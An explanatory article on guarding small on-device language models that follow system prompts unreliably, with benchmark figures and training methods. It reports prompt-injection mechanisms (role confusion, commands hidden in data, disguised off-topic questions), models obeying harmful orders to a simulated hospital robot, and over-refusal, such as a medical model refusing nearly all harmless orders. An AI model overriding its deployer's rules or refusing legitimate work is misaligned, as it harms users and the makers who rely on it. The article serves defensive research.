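# Safety guardrails for small on-device language models that do not reliably follow system prompts

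## Small models on devices and the instructions they are given

A small language model is a text-generating neural network compact enough to run on a phone or an embedded computer. It can run on-device, meaning the user's own hardware computes the answer without a server. The large models behind public chatbots run in data centers, and the user's device only sends text and displays the reply. "Small" has no official definition, but about 4 billion parameters in use at a time is a workable upper limit. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses them to calculate which token (a short piece of text, three or four characters in English) should come next, adds that token to the text, and repeats.

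Companies that build a product on a small on-device model mostly steer it with a system prompt, a passage placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. The system prompt often also serves as the product's safety guardrail, meant to keep the model from giving harmful or off-limits answers, but small models follow it unreliably. The usual measure of this is instruction adherence, which is how often a model does what an instruction says, as distinct from whether it can do the underlying task.

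One hypothetical example is a countertop oven with a microphone, a speaker, a 3-billion-parameter model and no network connection. Its maker has written a system prompt with three rules: discuss only cooking, give no medical advice, and never set the oven above 230 °C. The owner and the owner's children and guests all talk to it.

The oven's maker has several reasons to run the model on the device instead of a server. A kitchen microphone picks up much more than recipe questions, and with an on-device model none of that audio has to leave the room. Answers come without a network delay, even when the Wi-Fi is down. A server also costs the maker money for every question over the life of an oven that the customer paid for once, while on-device computation costs the maker nothing further. Apple promotes its own framework to app developers for much the same reasons, which the developer guide *Apple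 Foundation Models* summarizes as offline use, no network round trip and no charge per token.

### Memory, and how small is small

The main limit is memory. A device needs the weights it is using in fast working memory, and the sum is short:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At the common 16 bits per weight, a 3-billion-parameter model takes 6 GB, more than most phones can spare. Quantization reduces this by storing the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 3 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 billion bytes, or 1.5 GB. In its *Tech Report 2025*, Apple (2025) describes compressing most of the weights of the roughly 3-billion-parameter model in its phones to 2 bits, for which the formula gives about 0.75 GB. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 67.8 to 64.4 as a result.

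Working memory comes on top. For each token in the conversation the model keeps intermediate results, so a longer conversation takes more room. This is one reason why on-device models get a short context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. Apple's *TN3193*, a technical note for developers, gives the window of its on-device model as 4,096 tokens. By Apple's own conversion that is 12,000 to 16,000 characters of English, and the developer's instructions, the user's questions, the descriptions of any tools and the model's answers all have to share it. (Apple's servers allow 32,000 tokens, according to a post in the developer forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*.)

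Apple advises developers to keep instructions to between one and three paragraphs and to leave out large amounts of background or policy, because long instructions use up tokens and may lower the quality of the answers. This leaves little room for safety rules. Apple's *Prompting an on-device foundation model* also warns that a small model can manage a couple of rules of the form "if the person asks about X, do Y", but that too many of them weaken its ability to follow instructions at all. Apple recommends moving these conditions out of the prompt and into ordinary program code.

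Parameter counts are a less reliable guide to which models can run on a device than they used to be. In June 2026 Apple announced two on-device models. AFM 3 Core is a conventional "dense" model that uses all 3 billion of its parameters to produce every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. At 4 bits per weight, 20 billion parameters would fill 10 GB, and the phones that run this model have 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage. When a prompt arrives, a small dense block selects a set of "experts" (groups of weights), and the device copies them into working memory alongside a set of weights that are always active. Sparse models normally make a new selection for every token, but flash is too slow for that, so the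 device keeps one selection for a whole prompt and revises it only periodically.

The sparse model in Google's Gemma 4 family also activates about 4 billion parameters per token, but it has to hold all 26 billion in memory. Google says this takes 14.4 GB even with 4-bit weights, so nobody will run it on a phone soon. At the small end of the family, the "effective 2B" model needs 2.9 GB at 4 bits, while the formula gives 1 GB for 2 billion parameters. Part of the gap is a 20% allowance for overhead, and most of the rest is large lookup tables that the "2B" figure excludes. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* reports that a special mobile format reduces the same model to about 1 GB.

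So two models with the same number of active parameters can differ several times over in how much they store, and perhaps in how well they follow instructions. Apple's announcement of AFM 3 Core Advanced reports gains in speech and dictation but not in instruction following, so whether it follows instructions better remains an open question. Much of a small model's ability can also come from distillation rather than size. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Apple trained its 2025 on-device model this way for the last tenth of its main training run.

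### How a system prompt reaches the model

Apple's framework gives developers a separate field for the system prompt, but the software joins everything into a single sequence of tokens before the model reads it. Role tags in the sequence mark who wrote what. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes a format that starts with a marker that opens a turn, followed by the word "system", the developer's text, and a marker that closes the turn. The user's words are wrapped the same way, with "user" in place of "system". The sequence ends with an opening marker and the word "model", and the model continues the text from there. In the oven example, the 230 °C rule and a guest's request for 260 °C are a few dozen tokens apart in the same sequence.

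Some model families added a system role only fairly recently. Gemma models before the fourth generation had none, and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* tells developers to put their instructions in the user's first message. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how models handle conflicting instructions, mentions other models that accept a system message but do not distinguish it from the user's message.

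The model processes the tags like any other tokens. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, from a table with one row per token, so the word "oven" gets the same vector in the maker's rule as in the guest's request. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that the later layers also receive each token's position, but not its rank. They add that the signal from a handful of marker tokens probably fades over a long input, and that an attacker who learns the markers can exploit them.

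Databases and operating systems keep commands separate from data, which is a basic defense against entire classes of attack. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) observe in *ASIDE* that current language models have no built-in equivalent, so a model has to infer from context which text to carry out and which to process. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, built thousands of training examples in which context cannot settle this. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Each is a command that takes the other as its data. The only reason to prefer the system's command is a convention that the system outranks the user, which the model has to learn.

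It learns it through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, state the convention exactly. Messages rank in the order system (the model's provider), developer (whoever builds the application), user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the i-th message in the ranking would accept. Then, working down from the top:

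Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If someone asks the oven to answer in French, the assistant should switch to French, because it can do so while still talking about cooking and breaking no rule. If the same person asks how much ibuprofen is safe to take, the assistant should decline, because any reply that satisfied the request would be medical advice, which its rules don't allow.

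No part of the model computes these sets. The formula describes the behavior that training rewards, and the trained model approximates it, well or badly. Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that this behavior depends on training. They fine-tuned two models of 9 and 12 billion parameters on conflicts between system and user, then measured the ratio of each model's performance under conflict to its performance on the same tasks without conflict. On tasks that the training had not covered, the ratio rose by 34.3 points for the smaller model and 19.4 for the larger. Both models are too large for the oven, so the size of the gain may not carry over. The review of earlier work in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also finds that models rarely respect the ranking robustly without extra training, and that spelling out the ranking in the prompt helps little. Apple's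 *Instructions*, the reference page for that separate field, says only that the model is "typically trained to obey" the developer's instructions over commands in the user's prompts.

Researchers have tried to build the distinction into the model itself. Wu and colleagues add a learned vector for the author's role to every token. Zverev and colleagues rotate the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so that later layers receive different vectors for "oven" in a command and "oven" in a document. On a test of whether models carry out commands only when they appear in the instruction part of the input, the rotation raised scores by 12 to 44 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Yet on one benchmark of commands hidden in data, attacks still succeeded 28% of the time, down from 46%. Both methods label where a token came from, but the model still has to be trained to act on the label, and training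 again makes this more likely without guaranteeing it.

### Harm rules and product rules

The oven's assistant has two sets of rules. The company that made the model sets general rules against harmful content, such as slurs or help with weapons. These rules apply to every product, and the company knows them before release, so it can train the model to follow them. The oven's maker sets the deployment policy, which contains the rules for this one product, and usually writes it later, in the prompt.

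A deployment policy can have little to do with harm. "Discuss only cooking" rules out a question about football. The 230 °C limit depends on one oven's insulation, which no model developer could have known about. The ban on medical advice is less clear-cut. A general-purpose assistant would rightly explain how to cool a burn, but the oven's maker forbids medical advice because it does not trust a 3-billion-parameter model with doses. Apple divides the work in the same way. Its framework includes basic protection against harmful input and output, and Apple gives developers guidelines for the safety of their own apps.

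The oven's maker could also train its policy into the model. Apple offers developers a kit for training small add-ons to its on-device model, but each add-on works with only one version of the model, so developers must train again after every update. Apple recommends this route only for advanced uses. Training can also cause over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a harmless request. For example, a model trained heavily against violence may decline to explain how to kill a lobster. Guo and colleagues describe how easily over-refusal arises, giving the example of a model that is rewarded for guarding passwords and can learn to refuse whenever a password comes up. They therefore include harmless requests that look forbidden in their dataset and count refusing them as a failure.

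### What an offline device lacks

A company that runs its assistant on a server can respond when the prompt fails. It can learn from its logs that people have found a phrase that gets the assistant talking about drug doses, and change the prompt for everyone the same afternoon. It can also run a large classifier over every conversation and ban accounts. The maker of an oven with an offline assistant never hears about the phrase and has no accounts to ban. Even if it did hear, the correction would have to wait for an update that the owner may never install, and any classifier would have to fit in the memory that the model has left over.

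Phones fall in between. Apple's on-device model changes with operating system updates, and Apple learns of failures partly from feedback that users and developers choose to send. Running a model on a server doesn't guarantee logs either. Apple says its private cloud service never stores user data, so some of what the oven lacks is due to privacy rather than hardware.

The model can only write a request containing the name of a function and a temperature. The oven's ordinary software has to read that request and carry it out, which works in the oven maker's favor.

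Developers and governments have four main responses to small models that do not reliably follow system prompts. One is to train safe behavior into the model, so that it depends less on the prompt. Another is to add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt, an answer or a proposed action as allowed or not. Whether people tolerate a guard model depends on its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. A device maker can also limit what the device can say and do, either with a temperature cap in ordinary code or with constrained decoding, which restricts the output to a fixed format or list by blocking all other tokens during generation. Finally, governments can regulate the release of models or the sale of products that contain them, though release rules do little to control an open-weight model already in circulation, since anyone can download, run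 and alter its weights.

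## How well small models follow instructions

All four responses start from the premise that small models do not reliably follow system prompts. Recent evidence strongly supports this for models of up to about 2 billion parameters. At 4 billion the evidence is mixed, because a change of wording can determine whether a model follows an instruction. Size is only one of several causes, and some very large models follow instructions little better than small ones.

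### Knowing the answer and changing it

When a small model gives a wrong reply, it may have failed to follow the instruction or been unable to do the task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separate these possibilities by asking every question twice, once with a normal instruction and once with an instruction that conflicts with the usual aim of the task. The conflicting instruction is to pick a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, report the opposite sentiment when classifying a text as positive or negative, and return twice the correct answer in arithmetic. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on nine datasets, and worded each instruction in three ways.

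Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate. It covers only the questions that a model answers correctly under the normal instruction, and it is the share of those for which the model repeats the correct answer under the conflicting one:

failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the normal instruction

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions right. When told to pick a wrong option, it still picks the right one on 64 of those 80, so its failure rate is 64 ÷ 80 = 80%. The failure rate excludes the other 20 questions because a model that does not know an answer will often pick a wrong option by accident, which would look like following the instruction.

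For four of the nine datasets, the failure rates (in percent, averaged over the three wordings) were:

| Parameters | RACE-Middle (reading) | ARC-Challenge (science) | FinancialPhraseBank (sentiment) | MultiArith (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
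| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

On RACE-Middle, a set of school reading exercises, the smallest model got 70% of the questions right. When told to avoid the right answers, it still gave almost all of the same answers. The rate of this failure fell from 95.72% in the smallest model to 4.15% in the largest.

A model that picked letters at random would repeat the right one a quarter of the time, and a model that guessed sentiments at random would repeat the right one half the time. On financial news, the 4-billion model's 32.5% is therefore better than chance, though not by much, and the 9-billion model's 57.3% is worse. The arithmetic figures need more caution. The measure counts only a repeat of the original answer as a failure. A model that should double 12 but answers 19 does not add to the rate, so the 2-billion model's low figure doesn't mean that it was doubling its answers.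 That model also solved only about 11 of the 180 MultiArith problems in the first place, very few to calculate a rate from.

Wording mattered most for models in the middle of the size range. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3% on financial news, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. With only three values, a spread that wide means the model followed one wording nearly every time and failed to follow another most of the time. The 4-billion model's spread on ARC-Challenge was 28 points, while the 27-billion model's was under half a point. An oven maker's 3-billion model is just below the sizes where this happens, and the company could easily test one phrasing of a rule, find that it works, and ship a different one.

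The largest model solved 97% of the MultiArith problems under the normal instruction, but its failure rate was 17.73%, up from 5.19% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

The study has some large gaps when applied to the oven. It covers only one model family, and none of its instructions was a safety rule. The instruction was in the same message as the question, so the study doesn't test whether a model gives more weight to a system prompt than to a user. Farajidizaji and Raina also switched off the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For multiple choice and sentiment, they read only the first token, so the model had to find the right answer and reverse it in a single step. That may explain some of the small models' failures, but as Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge, their measure cannot show why a model fails.

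### Large models that do little better

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 ordinary writing tasks, with one formatting rule in the system message and a contradictory one in the user's message, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. A program checked which rule each reply obeyed. When there was no conflict, the models followed the rules between 75% and 91% of the time. In a conflict, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model obeyed only the system message's rule 10.1% of the time, and the 70-billion version, with almost nine times as many parameters, did so 16.4% of the time. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini, at 40.8% against 45.8%.

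These models are about two years old and none has fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures are a poor guide to models on phones in late 2026. The results still show that a model can follow a rule without giving it priority. The 70-billion-parameter model could follow "at least ten sentences" but had not learned to put the system prompt's version ahead of a conflicting one.

Training data seems to explain a good part of how well small models follow system prompts. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real assistants, generated user messages that either fit or conflicted with them, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this data. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-4o mini on all their tests of system-prompt following. It also beat DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model many times its size. R1's prompt format puts the system text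 at the start of the conversation with no marker to identify it, and Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that its developer had other priorities. The comparison shows that two models of the same size can behave very differently, though it doesn't establish that such training is enough for a product.

Mu and colleagues also took an existing test of simple, checkable rules, such as length limits and required words, and moved the rules from the user's message to the system message. Models that followed the rules well in one place did not always do so in the other. The failure rates that Farajidizaji and Raina measured could therefore be higher or lower than the rates for rules in a system prompt.

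### Adding rules

Every model in these tests follows instructions less reliably when given more rules. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules, with no conflicts and no attempts to trick the models. The pass rates of five large models fell toward zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts they had collected contained 5.1 rules on average.

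Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, repeated the exercise with newer models and many more rules. Each model had to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules at once, mostly words to include or avoid, and a program checked every rule. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 93.8% of its essays, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 58.8%. With 40 rules, the five models' rates ranged from 9% to 31%, and with 80 rules, no model exceeded 2%.

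Some decline is inevitable, because a perfect essay needs every rule to hold at once. If each rule failed independently with a fixed probability, the chance of a perfect essay under 80 rules would be the chance under 10 rules raised to the eighth power. For Sonnet 5 that is 0.938⁸, or about 60%. The actual figure was zero, so the rules must interfere with one another. (An essay that has to include some words and avoid dozens of others is also a harder essay to write.)

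Eliav also compared putting rules in the system prompt with putting the same rules in the user's message. At 160 rules, moving them to the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 points in one model, reduced it by 8.7 in another, and made no clear difference in a third. So the system prompt may not be the best place for a rule.

Among the models in these two tests whose sizes are public, the smallest has 27 billion parameters, so it is unknown how many rules a phone-sized model can follow reliably. Apple advises developers to use no more than a couple of conditional rules, which suggests the number is small. The oven example has only three rules, but a real product would soon need exceptions to them. For instance, "No medical advice" would need an exception for food allergies and probably another for choking.

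### Staying on the assigned subject

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that most closely matches the oven's first rule. It has system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as one that books medical appointments. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, and gives examples of good answers and refusals. The benchmark tests each assistant with valid questions, off-topic questions from a general-knowledge exam, and the same exam questions reworded to sound like part of the assistant's job. For the oven, a reworded question could be a fractions exercise presented as a recipe quantity.

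The overall score combines the share of valid questions that the assistant accepts (A) with the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions (R):

score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, so an assistant cannot score well by refusing everything. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model accepted 98.48% of valid questions. It refused 59.57% of plain off-topic questions and 9.10% of disguised ones, which makes R 34.3% and the score 50.9. The English results without thinking mode, with acceptance turned round into refusal for easier comparison, include these:

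| Model | Refuses valid questions (%) | Refuses plain off-topic (%) | Refuses disguised off-topic (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 0.6 billion | 26.2 | 36.7 | 2.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen-3, 1.7 billion | 18.4 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3, 4 billion | 1.5 | 59.6 | 9.1 | 50.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 billion | 32.8 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 12.5 | 99.0 | 46.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 0.4 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
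| Qwen-3, 235 billion | 1.0 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model refused valid questions and plain off-topic questions at almost the same rate, so the rule had practically no effect. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was nearly as bad, and its middling score of 48.6 comes from refusing about a third of all questions. Of the four models small enough for a phone, only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model clearly refused off-topic questions more often than valid ones, and it still answered four in ten plain off-topic questions.

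Above that size, larger models do not always score higher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only three points more than the 4-billion Qwen. The 8-billion Qwen beat the 235-billion one, though it did so by refusing one valid question in eight. Two large closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 97, so the task is feasible.

Thinking mode had inconsistent effects. It raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 50.9 to 78.7, but lowered the 8-billion model's from 79.3 to 42.1 and the 1.7-billion model's from 17.4 to 3.8. Lei and colleagues suspect that a chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to justify accepting a disguised question. That explanation fits the average result but not the 4-billion model's. Written-out reasoning also takes time and uses up a phone model's short context window.

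Answering one off-topic question can make a model less likely to refuse others later in the conversation, which matters for a device that a family talks to all evening. Lei and colleagues tested this with a human-resources assistant by having each model first answer a disguised off-topic question. The 70-billion-parameter Llama then refused 53.0% of plain off-topic questions, down from 99.6%. All five models tested, each with at least 15 billion parameters, became much worse at refusing disguised questions, but not all became worse at refusing plain ones.

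### Why system text loses its authority

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well several models had learned what role tags imply. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to each piece of text. Only the tags differed between roles in the training text, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text whose style suggested one role while its tag stated another. The models' internal activity mostly matched the style. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, and conclude that models identify a text's role much more by its style than by its tag.

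If that is right, the oven maker's rules have authority mainly because they sound like a developer's rules, and any other text that sounds the same can gain some of that authority. This would help explain why Geng and colleagues found the system label so weak, and why stronger labels have had mixed success. When Mu and colleagues tried their own version of Wu and colleagues' role vectors on four models, it tended to help a little but did not clearly improve results on the tests with the most hostile users.

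Role confusion does not explain every failure. A guest who asks the oven about football is not imitating anybody, yet the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 40% of such questions. Lei and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that the user's question weakens the influence of earlier instructions because it is the last thing the model processes before replying. The two explanations are compatible. Ye and colleagues point out that replies alone cannot show which one applies, because a model that misidentifies the user as the developer will produce the same text as one that distinguishes them but does not act on the difference. Their most detailed case study used a 20-billion-parameter model, so applying their account to phone-sized models is still an extrapolation.

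### Whether a reminder helps

If a model stops following its rules, an obvious fix is to repeat them. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each user message instructing the model to go back to the system prompt before replying. The score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 53.9 to 95.0, and that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 65.1 to 91.9. Both models could evidently apply the rules already. But the same sentence reduced the share of valid questions that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 accepted from 73.7% to 37.1%. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model improved in English, but in Hindi its acceptance of valid questions fell from 66.6% to 18.6%. Lei and colleagues did not report this test for any model small enough for a phone.

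Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 language models, including small ones, by having them control a simulated robot in a hospital room. They gave the models 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless counterparts. Another language model judged whether each response broke a principle of medical ethics, and on average 54.4% of responses did. The system prompt described the robot's role, its skills and the room, so that figure mostly reflects the models' training.

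Nakao and Takemoto then gave the 17 models with violation rates above 80% a reminder to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. They put it at the start of the system prompt and repeated it after each order. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. The rate rose only for Gemma-3 with 1 billion parameters and Phi-4-mini, both small enough for a phone, and the increases were slight.

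The reminder had its most striking effect on medgemma-4b-it, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, where it raised the refusal rate on harmless orders from 7.0% to 96.3%. A robot that refuses nearly every legitimate request is useless on a ward. The model still committed violations on at least 71.9% of the harmful orders, as did the other 16 models, so the reminder made it far more reluctant but no better at telling harmful orders from harmless ones.

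The wording of the reminder may be part of the problem, because it mentions harmful "content" but names no forbidden action. A robot's maker could write a more specific reminder. The sentence that worked so well on the 70-billion-parameter Llama referred the model back to a detailed list of what it could and could not do.

Some evidence suggests that weaker models gain the most from safety instructions. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office tasks that require software tools, such as calendars and order databases. Safety instructions in the system prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points out of 100. They had little effect on the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.4 points, Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.3 and GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3. Naik and colleagues conclude that weaker models respond more to instructions, while strong ones already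 behave as the instructions ask.

This pattern is weak evidence about a 3-billion-parameter model, because it rests mainly on DeepSeek and even the weakest of the six models is far too large for a phone. The score also measures whether the model completed the task with the right tools, and choosing the wrong tool was one of DeepSeek's main weaknesses, so the "safety" instructions may have helped only as advice on which tool to use. Most of the authors work for Vectara, which sells agent software, and they were comparing the prompt with their own checking system, which did better on all six models. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found no significant overall benefit from a safety prompt. The benefit it did find was mostly in proprietary models, with little or none in open ones.

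These results most plausibly mean that a reminder can bring out an ability the model already has from training, but can do little if training has not provided it. Nakao and Takemoto explain their own result in much the same way. A phone-sized model may well lack the ability, and a reminder can then make it more likely to refuse requests in general, as happened with medgemma-4b-it. A device maker who wants to use a reminder should measure how often the model refuses ordinary requests before and after adding it.

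### Ignoring, misunderstanding and over-applying a rule

"Does not follow the system prompt" covers several different failures, and they call for different fixes.

An oven assistant told to discuss only cooking is ignoring its instructions if it explains football's offside rule even though its model can correctly state that football is not cooking. The clearest sign of this failure is a model that follows a rule given alone but drops it when another instruction conflicts with it, as in the tests by Geng and colleagues. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned the conflict in about a fifth of its replies in some of those tests, but it followed the system's rule alone in just 31% of those replies.

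A model can also misunderstand a rule, responding to it but applying it to the wrong requests. The oven's model might treat a question about salt and blood pressure as cooking, or refuse a question about knives. A simple check is to subtract the refusal rate on valid questions from the refusal rate on plain off-topic ones. In Lei and colleagues' results, the gap is 58 percentage points for the 4-billion Qwen, 10.5 for the 0.6-billion version, 2.3 for Phi-4-mini and 0.2 for the 1.7-billion Qwen. A gap near zero means that the model refuses without regard to the rule. Repeating the rule more emphatically is unlikely to help such a model. It needs a simpler rule or better training, or another component has to make the decision.

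A model can also roughly understand a rule but apply it too broadly. For example, an oven assistant told not to give medical advice might refuse to say how long to roast a chicken because undercooked chicken makes people ill. The same model can both over-apply rules and disobey them. In the hospital-robot test, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused 57% of harmless orders, the highest rate among all 72 models before any reminder. Yet it also violated medical ethics on more than 60% of the harmful orders, as did every other Llama in the test.

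A single compliance score is therefore a poor guide for a device maker. A test of the oven should include requests that clearly fit the rules, requests that clearly break them and borderline requests, each in several wordings, and should report the refusal rate for each kind.

### Whether the problem is temporary

Newer models behave better. Nakao and Takemoto estimated the separate effects of size and release date across 45 open-weight models released between January 2024 and April 2026. A model one standard deviation newer than average had a violation rate 13 points lower, with size held constant, and a model one standard deviation larger had a rate 10.5 points lower, with date held constant. If that trend continues, 3-billion-parameter models should keep getting safer without getting larger. However, the finding concerns obedience to harmful orders, which developers everywhere train against.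 It may not extend to rules such as discussing only cooking, which no developer trains a general-purpose model to follow.

The instruction-following scores that developers publish for new models are weak evidence that a model will follow its system prompt when a user contradicts it. The best-known test, IFEval, checks simple requirements such as length, keywords and format. Geng and colleagues chose their formatting rules from IFEval because models do well on them, but the same models let the user override the system prompt in most conflicts. A 2026 model with under 4 billion parameters and an excellent IFEval score could still fail in the same way.

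Running the same tests on models of a fixed size from successive generations would give better evidence. In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rates on science questions and sentiment dropped sharply between 2 and 4 billion parameters. If the drop comes between 1 and 2 billion in the next family, and below 1 billion in the one after, then the problem is temporary for phones and will later be solved on cheaper devices too. A strong result would be a model under 4 billion parameters that accepts at least 95% of valid questions and refuses at least 95% of off-topic ones, disguised or not. It would have to do this with the rules in the system prompt, in several wordings, over a long conversation, and with its weights compressed as they would be on the device. If the drop stays between 2 and 4 billion from one generation to the next, size itself is probably the limit.

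The best closed models nearly pass such a test, so the task itself does not make passing impossible. But Claude Opus 4.1 still answered about one in twenty disguised questions. An oven maker could accept that error rate for questions about football, but not for the temperature limit.

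## The case for training safe behavior into the small model

A small model that often fails to follow a written rule can still behave as the rule requires if training makes that behavior its default. The model then doesn't have to find the rule among thousands of tokens, identify who wrote it and prioritize it over the latest message. Training the behavior into the weights also doesn't increase the model's memory use or slow its answers. The behavior needs no network connection and uses none of a phone model's short context window.

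Two experiments suggest that this argument is stronger for small models than for large ones. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before programming tasks. This improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters but lowered those of smaller ones. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote down general lessons from math problems it had worked through. Adding these lessons to the context of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions made them worse at math, but training them to answer as the larger model did with the lessons in its context made them better. Neither experiment involved safety rules, but in both, small models did not benefit from text that helped a larger one.

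### Refusals, preferences and teachers

The simplest method is fine-tuning on refusals and safe answers. A developer collects requests, pairs each with the reply the model should give, and adjusts the weights to make every token of that reply more probable. For the oven, the developer would pair a question about ibuprofen with a short refusal, and a question about pink chicken with a safe cooking temperature. The safe answers matter as much as the refusals, because a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse everything.

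Preference training uses two replies to each request, a better and a worse one. In a common version, direct preference optimization, the developer minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) ÷ π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) ÷ π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls as the model shifts toward the better reply and away from the worse one. A pair can mark a fine distinction, for example by ranking a useful answer about food allergies above a needless refusal.

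In distillation, a larger, already aligned model writes the training replies. The small model can learn to copy the finished replies or to match the probabilities that the larger model assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information.

Training a small model to copy a cautious larger one can make the small model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three smaller models on its replies. They then tested the smaller models on 3,150 other harmful prompts. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave unsafe answers to 5.0% of these prompts before fine-tuning and 21.6% afterwards. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 5.7% to 8.3%, and a Llama model of the same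 size barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues blame this partly on the style of the teacher's replies. About a third were "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject without saying anything harmful. A small student may learn to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. Training on plain refusals alone brought the unsafe rate below its starting point for Llama (12.5% to 5.9%) and Qwen (5.7% to 4.0%). Gemma, the smallest of the three and the only one that would fit on a phone, still got worse, at 12.0%. All the test prompts were harmful, so a student that refused everything would have scored perfectly. All three students also got worse at grade-school math.

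### Learning from a prompt and then removing it

Context distillation suits a product's own rules better, because it starts from the system prompt that the maker has already written. Askell and colleagues introduced the technique. The teacher sees the system prompt and the user's message x, while the student sees only x. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize

KL(p_teacher(y | prompt, x) ‖ p_student(y | x))

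averaged over many messages, where y is a reply. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) ÷ q(y))

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose someone asks the oven about ibuprofen. The teacher, which is given the maker's rules, declines with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1. The untrained student declines with probability 0.2 and answers with probability 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. Once the student declines with probability 0.85, the divergence is about 0.01, and the student behaves almost as if it had been given the rules.

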